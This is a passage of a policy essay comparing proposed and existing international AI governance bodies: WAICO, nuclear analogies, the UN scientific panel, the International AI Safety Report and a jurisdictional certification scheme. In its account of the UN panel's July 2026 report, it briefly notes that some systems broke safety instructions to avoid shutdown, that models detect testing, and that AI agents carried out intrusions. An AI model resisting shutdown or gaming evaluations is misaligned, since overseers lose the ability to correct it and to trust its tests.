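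China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a useful test case for the theory. Premier Li Qiang announced it in Shanghai in July 2025 as an organisation that any sovereign state could join and that would help countries with little AI catch up. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares it with 14 other AI agreements and institutions by who may join, what each one prioritises, and how much of an organisation exists.

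Open membership suits WAICO's declared purpose. A country that joins to get help with AI has few rules to break, so admitting everyone does little to weaken compliance. If WAICO later tried to limit dangerous systems, open membership could let in countries that had no intention of obeying. The theory also suggests that members of an aid organisation will disagree mainly over who pays and who receives, so voting rules will matter a lot. If China supplied most of the money, it might want extra votes, as the large economies have in the IMF, while poorer members would presumably prefer one vote each. In June 2026 nobody knew which system WAICO would use. Guey and colleagues scored WAICO one out of five on whether it had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, the joint lowest score in their sample.

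Other parts of the comparison fit the theory less well. The OECD's AI Principles are voluntary, so there is nothing to enforce, but Guey and colleagues class entry to them as restricted. They think that Western-led bodies tend to admit countries that share certain values, and that China is building a rival institution because it is dissatisfied with the existing ones. Most of these authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they chose the sample of 15 that they scored, but their explanation is plausible. States may design an institution to compete with other states as well as to solve a shared problem.

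A more serious limit for AI is that the theory assumes states value future co-operation enough to resist a quick gain. Koremenos and colleagues deliberately exclude crises in which the immediate temptation is too strong. A government that believes it is about to win a decisive lead in AI may be in such a crisis.

### The review of nuclear comparisons

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works in English that use nuclear history, strategy or regulation to make recommendations about AI. Some study the early years of the bomb, and others look at military strategy, international agreements or national safety rules. Hatz lists the 2023 paper among the works that compare AI with several fields at once.

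She finds that the comparison is useful in three ways, even if AI is not much like nuclear technology. First, it provides concepts. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, suggesting that rival powers might deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence if each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Second, nuclear history provides warnings. Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead. Third, the old plans make bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took such plans seriously.

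None of these uses is a forecast. The last also doesn't prove that states will delegate control, since they only considered it. Hatz reports that most scholars who discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to track than uranium, companies play a much larger part in AI, and the world has no shared sense of danger like the one after Hiroshima. Mauricio Baker argues more hopefully that verifying an AI treaty could be about as hard as verifying nuclear agreements has been, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods early. Many of the scholars expect a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge.

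Hatz's selection rules favour the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. She left out works that discuss it without examining a nuclear case closely, and works that make no recommendations for AI. Someone who rejected the comparison in general terms would probably not be among the 43 she included. She cites such critics separately and replies that they overlook the comparison's other uses. That reply defends research well, but politicians who mention the IAEA often have in mind a model to copy, and the critics' objections apply directly to them.

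The failure of the Baruch Plan can also be used to support almost any lesson. In the 1970s the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented it as a lesson for the SALT II arms talks with the Soviet Union. Signore Galilei suggests that enforcing a few targeted rules may be far more feasible than creating one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty and that AI agreements should make doing so politically easier. Hatz describes work by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who say that rivals will reject any plan that locks in one country's lead, and work by Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues, who want to revive the idea of international control. Several of these views may be right, but a single plan that failed for so many reasons cannot show which.

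### The organisations that survived

Ho and colleagues name twelve precedents in their summary, counting the IAEA and its fuel bank separately, and all but the Atomic Development Authority exist. A list like this makes international organisations look easier to create than they are, because people rarely remember the ones that states discussed and dropped. In aviation, for example, ICAO is often cited, but Zaidi has also written about proposals between 1920 and 1945 for international control of aviation. He and Dafoe think these may be the next best comparison after the atomic case. States accepted ICAO, but no international body controls the world's aircraft.

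The bias matters little for the claim that states can delegate a task, since one success proves it, but it matters much more for forecasts, because nobody can estimate the chance that an AI agency will succeed by looking only at agencies that did. The atomic and aviation cases also suggest that the organisation states eventually accept may be much weaker than the one reformers first asked for, though two cases are too few to establish a general rule.

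An organisation's success may also depend on when it was founded. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. The Medicare breach and the other intrusions of 2026 have made the risks of AI agents easier to see, but they did far less harm than the destruction of a city.

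An institution's early choices can last a long time. Koremenos and colleagues point out that Japan and Germany could never reverse the 1944–45 decision to deny them permanent seats on the Security Council, even after they became major powers again. Anyone who copies an old institution's voting rules may therefore be copying the balance of power at its founding. The countries leading in AI at the time will probably found any new AI body, and other states may have to live with their rules long after the lead has changed hands.

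## A scientific commission on AI

The Commission on Frontier AI is the mildest of the four institutions in the 2023 paper, because its experts would only write reports. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned in 2023, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN created in 2025, now do much of the same work. Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's eleven authors, chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

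### What the Commission would do

Ho and colleagues wanted the Commission to gather experts to thoroughly assess important questions about AI. These included how AI could help poorer countries develop, how regulation affects innovation, who gets the benefits of AI, and which new abilities are dual-use, meaning people can use them for good or harm.

Ho and colleagues thought a commission would help because experts disagreed so much and might disagree more as AI systems multiplied. In 2023, respected researchers could not agree on whether AI might cause human extinction. Some dangers may also call for international action before anyone is harmed, and governments are unlikely to act together on a forecast that many of their own advisers reject.

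Ideally, people from many regions would sit on the Commission's main decision-making bodies, while scientists would dominate the working groups that write the reports. Ho and colleagues suggest that it could aim, like the IPCC, to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". The experts could then estimate how often a safety test misses dangerous behaviour, for example, but could not tell governments to ban the models that fail it.

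### How the climate, biodiversity and ozone panels work

The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists elected by member governments, picks the authors from the nominees. The authors, who are volunteers, read the published research on their subject and write a draft, which other experts review. Experts and governments then review a second draft. Finally, governments comment on the Summary for Policymakers, the short part that ministers and journalists read, and send delegates to a meeting that approves it line by line. The authors attend, and every change must be consistent with the full scientific report.

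The main benefit of this procedure is that a government can hardly dismiss a sentence it has already approved, but the procedure is slow. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the panels in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years and thinks approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

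The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) also asks governments to approve its summaries, and its assessments take about three years. Ho and colleagues were most interested in its "Conceptual Framework", a short agreed account of how nature, its benefits to people and the pressures on it relate to each other. The framework lets ecologists and economists describe their findings in the same terms. AI researchers also lacked shared terms in 2023, so one laboratory might call a model dangerous because it passed a chemistry exam while another called a similar model safe because it refused harmful requests.

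The ozone panel has the closest connection to law. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, member states must review their controls at least every four years in light of the latest science. The Scientific Assessment Panel writes its reports for those reviews, and governments do not edit them line by line. Members can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers.

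Ho and colleagues hope that consensus will produce "a shared desire" for precautions. The older panels give mixed support for this. Scientists have agreed for decades on the main cause of climate change while global emissions kept rising, but governments did phase out most of the chemicals that harm the ozone layer. Much of the difference comes from cost, since industry found substitutes for those chemicals fairly quickly. But the ozone scientists also report to governments that have already promised by treaty to act and to reconsider their measures by a set date, and a commission on AI would have no such treaty.

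### Thin science and political pressure

Ho and colleagues worried first that a commission would have too little research to assess. In a footnote, they cite a recent IPCC assessment that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote using 14,000 papers, though these figures cover only one of its three main volumes, on the physical science of climate change. Research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce by comparison, and the systems changed so fast that a finding about one model might not hold for the next. They therefore wanted the Commission to encourage new research by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. They also wanted members who worked at the cutting edge of the technology.

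They also feared that governments would push the experts towards conclusions that suited them, and asked for "a clear buffer" between the two groups. Copying the IPCC, whose member states also nominate its experts, could backfire. Climate science is an established discipline with its own standards, and colleagues will soon challenge a scientist who bends the evidence for a government. Research on advanced AI had much less of this protection.

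These problems make it difficult to choose members. A commission with members from every region will look fairer and may persuade more governments, but relatively few people in a few countries have worked on the most advanced systems. Ho and colleagues think that broad representation may therefore make it harder to reach a meaningful consensus. They call the Commission's aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubt that a politically broad body could achieve it. They suggest that advisory panels with less formal structure and less political authority might respond faster.

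### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to such a lighter panel. Governments commissioned it at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, without needing a treaty or UN vote. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 75 experts contributed to the interim edition and more than 100 to the latest.

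The International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they carry and how developers can reduce those risks. It includes little about benefits. It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026).

Bengio leads a group of writers who decide on the content. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came from universities, think tanks and testing organisations, including the Alan Turing Institute in London, the Carnegie Endowment in Washington and Concordia AI in Beijing. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD have named people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Australia's representative, for example, was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency. The panel cannot veto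 any of the text, so the report can be blunt, but no government has committed itself to the findings.

Britain pays for the work, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The institute also tests the leading companies' models under voluntary agreements, so it has an interest in how people judge such tests. Nothing suggests that it has steered the writers, but the project depends on one government's continued support.

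The editions have come out roughly yearly, which is still slow for AI. Bengio's team published two short updates between full editions, in October and November 2025, because so much had changed since January. This record is probably the best evidence for Ho and colleagues' guess that a lighter body could keep up. The first assessment came out a little over six months after the summit decision that led to it. The UN took about as long after creating its panel just to appoint the members and hold their first meeting.

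### How the UN chose its panel

The UN panel grew out of a recommendation by an advisory group that Guterres convened in 2023. Member states agreed in September 2024 to create one, and the General Assembly did so by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel to non-military AI and sets its membership at 40 people, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. Each year they must summarize existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The summary must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, the same rule that Ho and colleagues borrowed from the IPCC. Members may also write shorter briefs on particular topics.

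The Secretary-General ran an open call for candidates, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. He recommended 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

Only two members are American and only two are Chinese, though companies in those countries make almost all the leading general-purpose models. But nationality is a poor guide to expertise, since Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies, and at least two of them are not American.

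These four members illustrate a conflict of interest that Ho and colleagues overlooked. Their section on the Commission discusses pressure from governments at length but does not mention pressure from companies. They wanted experts from the cutting edge of development, and many of those people work for the companies whose products the panel assesses. Candidates for the UN panel had to disclose their conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so, but the Assembly did not require anyone to publish the disclosures.

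Governments also argued about how much influence they should have over the panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted some say over its administration and more involvement in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Governments did not settle how the panel should write its reports or handle disagreement. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, but the UN panel had to make its own.

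### The American objection

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The United States had requested the recorded vote, and its representative stated a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the organisation should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technology.

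The objection fits the US government's wider opposition to global rules on AI, but it does not describe this panel well, because the members can neither set rules nor recommend them. A stronger objection would be that a UN report on risks gives other countries arguments for regulating American companies. That is true, though giving governments such arguments is roughly the panel's purpose.

Ukraine's representative complained that the Russian member had close ties to state institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank. At the same meeting, China asked the scientists to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less expertise, as a "core issue". Britain urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

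So the panel's work became political, as Ho and colleagues had feared, before the panel had written anything. The vote did not stop the work, and the two American members kept their seats. It may do more damage later if the American government ignores the findings, because a consensus is meant to persuade governments to act and the United States has more of the world's AI industry than any other country.

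### Money, staff and independence

The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources" and invited donations, which must be public. The donors so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry.

The secretariat supports the panel, and the United Nations states in the FAQ that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. Three people from the UN's university helped with editing and drafting, and they answered to the panel on content. Staff from other agencies also took part, but the UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat. Oweke writes that member states had planned to draw on several agencies rather than put that office in charge of supporting the panel, because UN agencies compete for money and for control of AI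 policy.

### The July 2026 assessment

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. Guterres told the members at that meeting that they were "in a race against time" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The members met in person for three days and held more than 60 online meetings.

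The panel's main finding is that AI's abilities are growing faster than people can measure or govern them. It cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. The members write that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable.

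A second group of findings concerns inequality. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but far fewer of them live in poorer countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. The panel also describes the effects of companies neglecting some languages. In Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

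The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may be relying on weak evidence if they act now but may be too late if they wait for better evidence. The January 2025 edition of the safety report, written by Bengio's other group, had used the same phrase. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes of ethics, and found that few include a way to measure whether they work. It drew no confident conclusion about how AI affects jobs or productivity across whole economies, or about how much it would help someone start a pandemic.

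The bibliography has 386 numbered entries, whereas the climate volume drew on 14,000 papers. This suggests that the science is still thin, or at least that 40 people can cover little of it in a few months. Some works appear twice and one OECD study three times, probably because several groups wrote quickly and had no time to merge their lists. The panel calls the report preliminary and plans a comprehensive one for 2027.

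The panel's mandate also limits what it can find out, because members may only synthesise existing research. When the report came out, twelve days after the Medicare breach, not even OpenAI had noticed the breach. The panel correctly warned that agents were already violating instructions, but some of the most important evidence about agents is in company records that the panel has no right to see. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, argues more broadly that the UN studies AI's effects on society but has no real presence where companies build and test it.

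### What the critics said

A week after the report's release, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that readers cannot check whether the panel is independent, because it names its donors but not the amounts or conditions of their donations, and publishes no declarations of members' interests. They do not claim that anyone has captured the panel.

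This criticism is fair. The problem would be easy to fix, and there are several models to copy. The European Medicines Agency keeps a public database of its experts' declarations. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Like the UN panel, the IPCC relies on voluntary contributions, but it reports how much each government gives. Tucker and colleagues would go further and pool the panel's donations, so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work.

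They also object that the panel hid its disagreements. The Assembly's rules on the panel do not mention disagreement, but the members describe their task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. They published one text with a note that it represents a broad consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Readers cannot tell which points lack full support. A minister would want to know if three of the 40 members rejected the passage about losing control of AI, and even more so if fifteen did. The panel could attach agreed terms such as "high confidence" to its findings, as the IPCC does, without delaying its reports much.

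Tucker and colleagues are less convincing about evidence and priorities. They say that the panel warns against safety assessments by developers and then relies on "developer-adjacent" evidence, such as the doubling time for the length of tasks agents can complete. The best-known estimates of that kind come from METR, a non-profit that tests models but does not sell them. They also say that the panel gives most of its attention to catastrophic risk, reflecting the interests of prominent members, and much less to existing harms. But the summary's account of risk begins with sexual deepfakes, chatbots linked to deaths, and disinformation, and whole chapters deal with human rights, children and language. Their criticism of the panel's method is better founded, because the panel did not explain how it chose its topics. Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the advisory group that recommended creating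 the panel.

The panel has already blurred the line between informing and prescribing. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between companies, governments and scientists, which is a mild policy recommendation by a UN body in the UN's favour. The co-chairs were more forceful at the launch, where Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and the human species were "too high" (United Nations, 2026). Many scientists share her view, but a government that already distrusts the panel could quote it as proof of bias.

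### Barbados and the 2027 deadline

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which called for a risk framework. Its purpose was to narrow the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, WAM (2026), the United Arab Emirates' news agency, reported. (The count presumably leaves out the online meetings.)

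Meeting beside a summit gave the scientists an audience of ministers from countries that have little contact with AI companies. It also put them close to the people Ho and colleagues wanted to separate them from. Their deadlines already depend on the political calendar, because the annual report has to be ready for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Later in 2027 the Assembly will review its agreement on digital technology and may decide whether the panel continues. The panel will therefore publish its first comprehensive report shortly before governments can vote to close it, although its members' terms run until February 2029.

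### The 2023 design beside the two bodies

| Feature | Commission on Frontier AI (2023) | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Governments | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Subject | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Experts | Leading scientists in working groups, wide representation above them | Writers under one chair, with advisers from about 30 countries | 40 members from all regions, at most two per country |
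| Governments' say over the text | Perhaps line-by-line approval | Comments on drafts | None |
| Money and staff | Not specified | British government | UN staff and voluntary donations |
| Pace | Not specified | About yearly, with short updates | Yearly, with optional briefs |
| New research | Conferences, research agendas, a common framework | Reviews existing work | Reviews existing work and lists gaps |

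The biggest difference from the IPCC is that governments do not approve the UN panel's text. This addresses Ho and colleagues' fear of politicisation quite well, and it is the main reason the panel could publish in four months. The drawback is that no government has accepted anything in the report. An American or Chinese official can dismiss it as the work of 40 individuals, which is harder to do with a summary their own delegation approved. Governments could get some of the benefits of both approaches by letting the scientists publish freely every year and endorsing a short list of findings every few years.

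Neither group has a mandate to conduct new research, which Ho and colleagues thought a commission would need to do because so little existed. Far more research exists now than in 2023, but the UN panel still describes the institutions that could test models independently as "embryonic". Its list of evidence gaps could become a research agenda if someone funded the work. The panel defines its main terms but has not produced anything like the IPBES framework. The claim that agents "violate instructions" would mean more if laboratories agreed on what counts as a violation.

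The Commission and the UN panel also differ in subject. Ho and colleagues include dual-use abilities among the Commission's topics. The UN panel can discuss a criminal who uses AI to design a pathogen, but it considers the same risk outside its mandate when it involves the military. This is a serious gap, because the safety of advanced AI depends partly on what armed forces do with it, but governments probably would not have agreed to the panel without the exclusion.

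The lighter body behind the safety report started sooner than the UN panel and has published more often, but the UN panel has wider reach. It has members from countries such as Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and a regular place on the agenda of a meeting open to every state. Once its members started work, it was not much slower than the safety report. Before the Assembly settled the rules, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested a faster schedule, in which each working group would report every six months and publish special reports when something urgent came up. The panel could still use its topical briefs in this way, though Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

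The two bodies could also share the work. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants closer links between the UN panel, the British-funded report and a planned report from poorer countries (*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, 2026). Bengio's role in both existing groups makes closer links easy to arrange, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams. A third report by different scientists would be a better check on both, especially if it reached some different conclusions.

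It is much harder to tell whether either body has changed what governments do. At the UN's annual gathering of leaders in 2026, 135 speakers raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017. The break-ins by AI agents that summer were in the news for weeks and probably did more to cause the increase than any scientific assessment.

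## A body that sets international AI standards

A scientific panel can warn that AI agents break instructions, but it cannot make companies act. Ho and colleagues give part of the job of getting companies to act to the Advanced AI Governance Organization, whose first objective is to set common standards and help governments apply them.

Common standards would save work for regulators in small countries, who could not easily find out which safety tests matter. The standards would also put some pressure on governments that ignored them and give later negotiators a text to start from. Companies would gain too, since a developer that sells in forty countries might otherwise face forty sets of tests. Practical help, such as training officials, could also widen access to AI. Ho and colleagues expect that future laws may keep powerful systems out of countries with weak regulation, so a country that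 learns to regulate well could buy more of them.

Writing standards is easier than enforcing them. ISO had published more than 24,500 by 2023. Customers enforce some voluntary standards by paying more for certified products, such as wood with the Forest Stewardship Council's label. This is unlikely to work for the worst risks of AI, because buyers cannot see whether a developer tested its model properly, and the people the model harms may not be buyers. Aviation, banking and shipping are better examples, because a country that ignores the rules in those industries can lose money.

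### How a country pays for breaking the rules

ICAO's members agree on minimum safety standards, and each country puts them into its own law and appoints its own regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) explain in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that ICAO then audits how well each government supervises flying, leaving the airlines to the national regulator. The auditors examine the country's rules, including aviation law and operating instructions, and its practice, including how officials license people and deal with safety problems. If a country seems unable to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services properly, the auditors can record a "Significant Safety Concern". ICAO publishes each country's level of compliance.

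ICAO cannot ground airlines, but individual governments can. The FAA assesses whether countries meet ICAO's standards. If a country does not, the FAA can ban its airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. Because the FAA assesses countries rather than individual airlines, a careful airline can be banned for its government's failings, which gives it a good reason to press its government to comply.

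A country that does badly in an audit can also get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. ICAO later reported that the country had resolved the safety concern.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded to fight money laundering, reviews countries in a similar way. Its reviewers compare a country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations and use 11 "immediate outcomes" to judge whether the authorities carry the laws out. The FATF puts countries with weak measures on a "grey" or a "black" list, and banks elsewhere tend to treat business with a listed country as riskier. Many states that are not full members follow the recommendations anyway because they think it is in their interest.

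In shipping, the flag state is the country where a ship is registered, and it is responsible for making the ship follow the rules. Shipowners can often choose a lenient flag state. The port state is the country whose harbour the ship enters, and it has no reason to be lenient with a dangerous foreign vessel. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits its member states but cannot punish them. It relies on port states, which can detain or turn away ships from a country that has fallen short. Ships that have called at such a country's ports may also face expensive inspections and delays elsewhere.

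Trager and colleagues take the record of these organisations as a sign that the same approach could work for AI. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments agreed to create ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft and navigation also improved enormously in those 75 years, so ICAO explains only part of the fall in accidents. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, which is good evidence that its reviews and lists change laws. Trager and colleagues admit that it is hard to measure whether the reviews and lists reduce money laundering.

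### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager and colleagues published their proposal in August 2023, a month after the paper on the four models. Trager, Carnegie and Ho worked on both. Reuel, another co-author, had called in *The Economist* that April for an AI agency. Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft.

"International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach" proposes that states create an International AI Organization (IAIO). It would write standards with national regulators and then certify states. To be certified, a state would need laws that match the standards and a regulator able to enforce them. The regulator, not the IAIO, would deal with companies. The scheme covers civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as war and intelligence.

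This approach is called jurisdictional certification, and the main argument for it is that it protects developers' secrets. International staff who inspected a leading developer could learn its methods and pass them to a rival country. A national regulator would keep most of that information within the country. Governments would also find this approach easier to accept, since their own officials would keep control over their companies.

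The authors leave the content of the standards open but sketch one version, in which each state would have to issue three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ operations. They would describe the data, training method and hardware in advance, and they or outside testers would assess the risks.
- Companies that train such models would need a licence of their own, which would depend on their security and on whether they had followed the rules before.
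- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need one. Their operators would have to account for the chips and turn away unlicensed developers.

A country that cannot afford a regulator able to do all this could ask the IAIO to check its companies, while keeping the power to punish them.

The certificate matters because participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes a basic version, in which each country chooses whether to impose the restrictions, from a strong one, in which a country must write them into its own law to be certified. The strong version addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a state that breaks its promises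 usually hurts the punishers too, so each government hopes that another will do it. If every country's law already requires the punishment, it happens unless governments act together to stop it.

Trager and colleagues recognise that the strong version would be harder to start. It could also unravel if a large market left, because the others would then be bound by restrictions that no longer achieved much. To support the general idea of using trade, they cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. This may be partly because states include trade measures when they already care about the result.

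World trade law allows restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, as long as they are not arbitrary or a disguised way of protecting local firms. Trager and colleagues think their scheme would qualify, but they are less sure whether the exceptions cover the way a product is made as well as the product itself. This matters because a car whose engineers used an uncertified model may be identical to one whose engineers did not.

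### A country that fails certification

In this invented example, a middle-income country called Morland wants a certificate. Its parliament copies the three licences into law. The IAIO's assessors find nothing wrong with the text, but when they ask the regulator, which has nine staff, for its list of large data centres, it has none. The assessors then learn that an operator rented 4,000 chips to an unlicensed developer, who spent a few weeks training a model with three times the threshold amount of computing. Nobody tested whether the model would help someone make a toxin.

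The IAIO sets a deadline and offers to send trainers. Morland's finance ministry refuses to pay for more regulators, the deadline passes, and the IAIO refuses the certificate. Certified countries must then keep out a Morland company's hospital software because it runs on the untested model. They must also keep out software from a competitor that obtained every licence and tested its own model thoroughly, because the certificate applies to the whole country. Chipmakers in certified countries stop sending replacements for worn-out hardware. The competitor has a strong reason to lobby the finance ministry. Morland can either hire the regulators or ask the IAIO to check its companies.

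The scheme works well up to this point, but the developer can still use the 4,000 chips and put the model on the internet, where people in certified countries can download it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. The trade ban also has little effect on a country that sells no AI products abroad and already has the chips it wants. Jurisdictional certification is therefore a good way to influence commercial developers and the governments that depend on them, but a poor way to stop a state that wants a dangerous system for its own use.

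If the United States failed certification, every certified country would have to stop importing products that use American models, which many of its own companies rely on. In aviation, the United States was the largest market and helped enforce the rules on other countries. It also has the most leverage in AI, but it would have to accept the rules itself. If it refused, other countries would probably find a reason to keep importing the products.

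Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and leaving each leading state to supervise its own companies. Both measures would make joining easier, but the American government would still have no strong reason to join beyond the hope that certification would bind China too.

Access is also less reliable than the scheme assumes. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took them offline, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Trager and colleagues say certification would be necessary but probably not sufficient for a country to receive exports such as advanced chips. A government might therefore pay for a good regulator, earn certification and still lose access because of a dispute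 in Washington. Ho and colleagues suggest another reward, access to the AI systems of an international partnership, but that partnership would have to be created first.

### A club or a world body

A small club of like-minded countries could agree faster, share more information and set stricter standards. Trager, Kreps and Harack say in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that even a few major players could start one, because their trade rules would give others a reason to join. The FATF grew this way from a G7 project. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal's theory also favours a club here, because members can deny outsiders the benefit of market access.

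The usual objection is that countries resent rules they did not help to write. This is a serious objection, but a club can reduce the resentment by admitting anyone who meets published criteria and by giving outsiders some seats on its board from the start. Politics could still keep some countries out. AP reported that at the G7 summit in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called on democracies to regulate AI together and said that they ultimately want to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes. China could hardly join a club with that purpose, and it already has its own open organisation, WAICO. Two blocs might then certify their own members and ban each other's products, which would leave the most dangerous competition in AI unchanged.

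Trager and colleagues favor minimum standards for the whole world and stricter ones among allies. That seems the best available answer, but it depends on the United States and China agreeing on the minimum. The minimum may therefore have to be very modest at first, perhaps a duty to report serious incidents and a few shared tests.

The organisation does not have to belong to the UN. ISO is not a UN body, and neither is ICANN, the private non-profit corporation that manages internet domain names. States criticise ICANN for being beyond their control. Private bodies can usually work faster but have less authority over governments. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency. They think powerful countries agree less about AI than about aviation, so a UN agency might spend its time on their disputes.

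### Keeping up with the technology

Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting is slow and that AI may advance faster than standards can be set. Founding an organisation can be quick, however. In late 1944, representatives of 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the work and governments to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of the summit. The Bletchley summit took place three months after their proposal, but the governments there set no such timetable.

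Updating the standards would be harder than founding the body. With the threshold at 10²⁴ operations, for example, a developer that found a training method ten times as efficient could build an equally capable model with 10²³ operations and would no longer need a licence. The standard-setters should then lower the threshold, but only the developer would know about the discovery. Its home government might also want to keep the method from foreign officials, including those at the IAIO.

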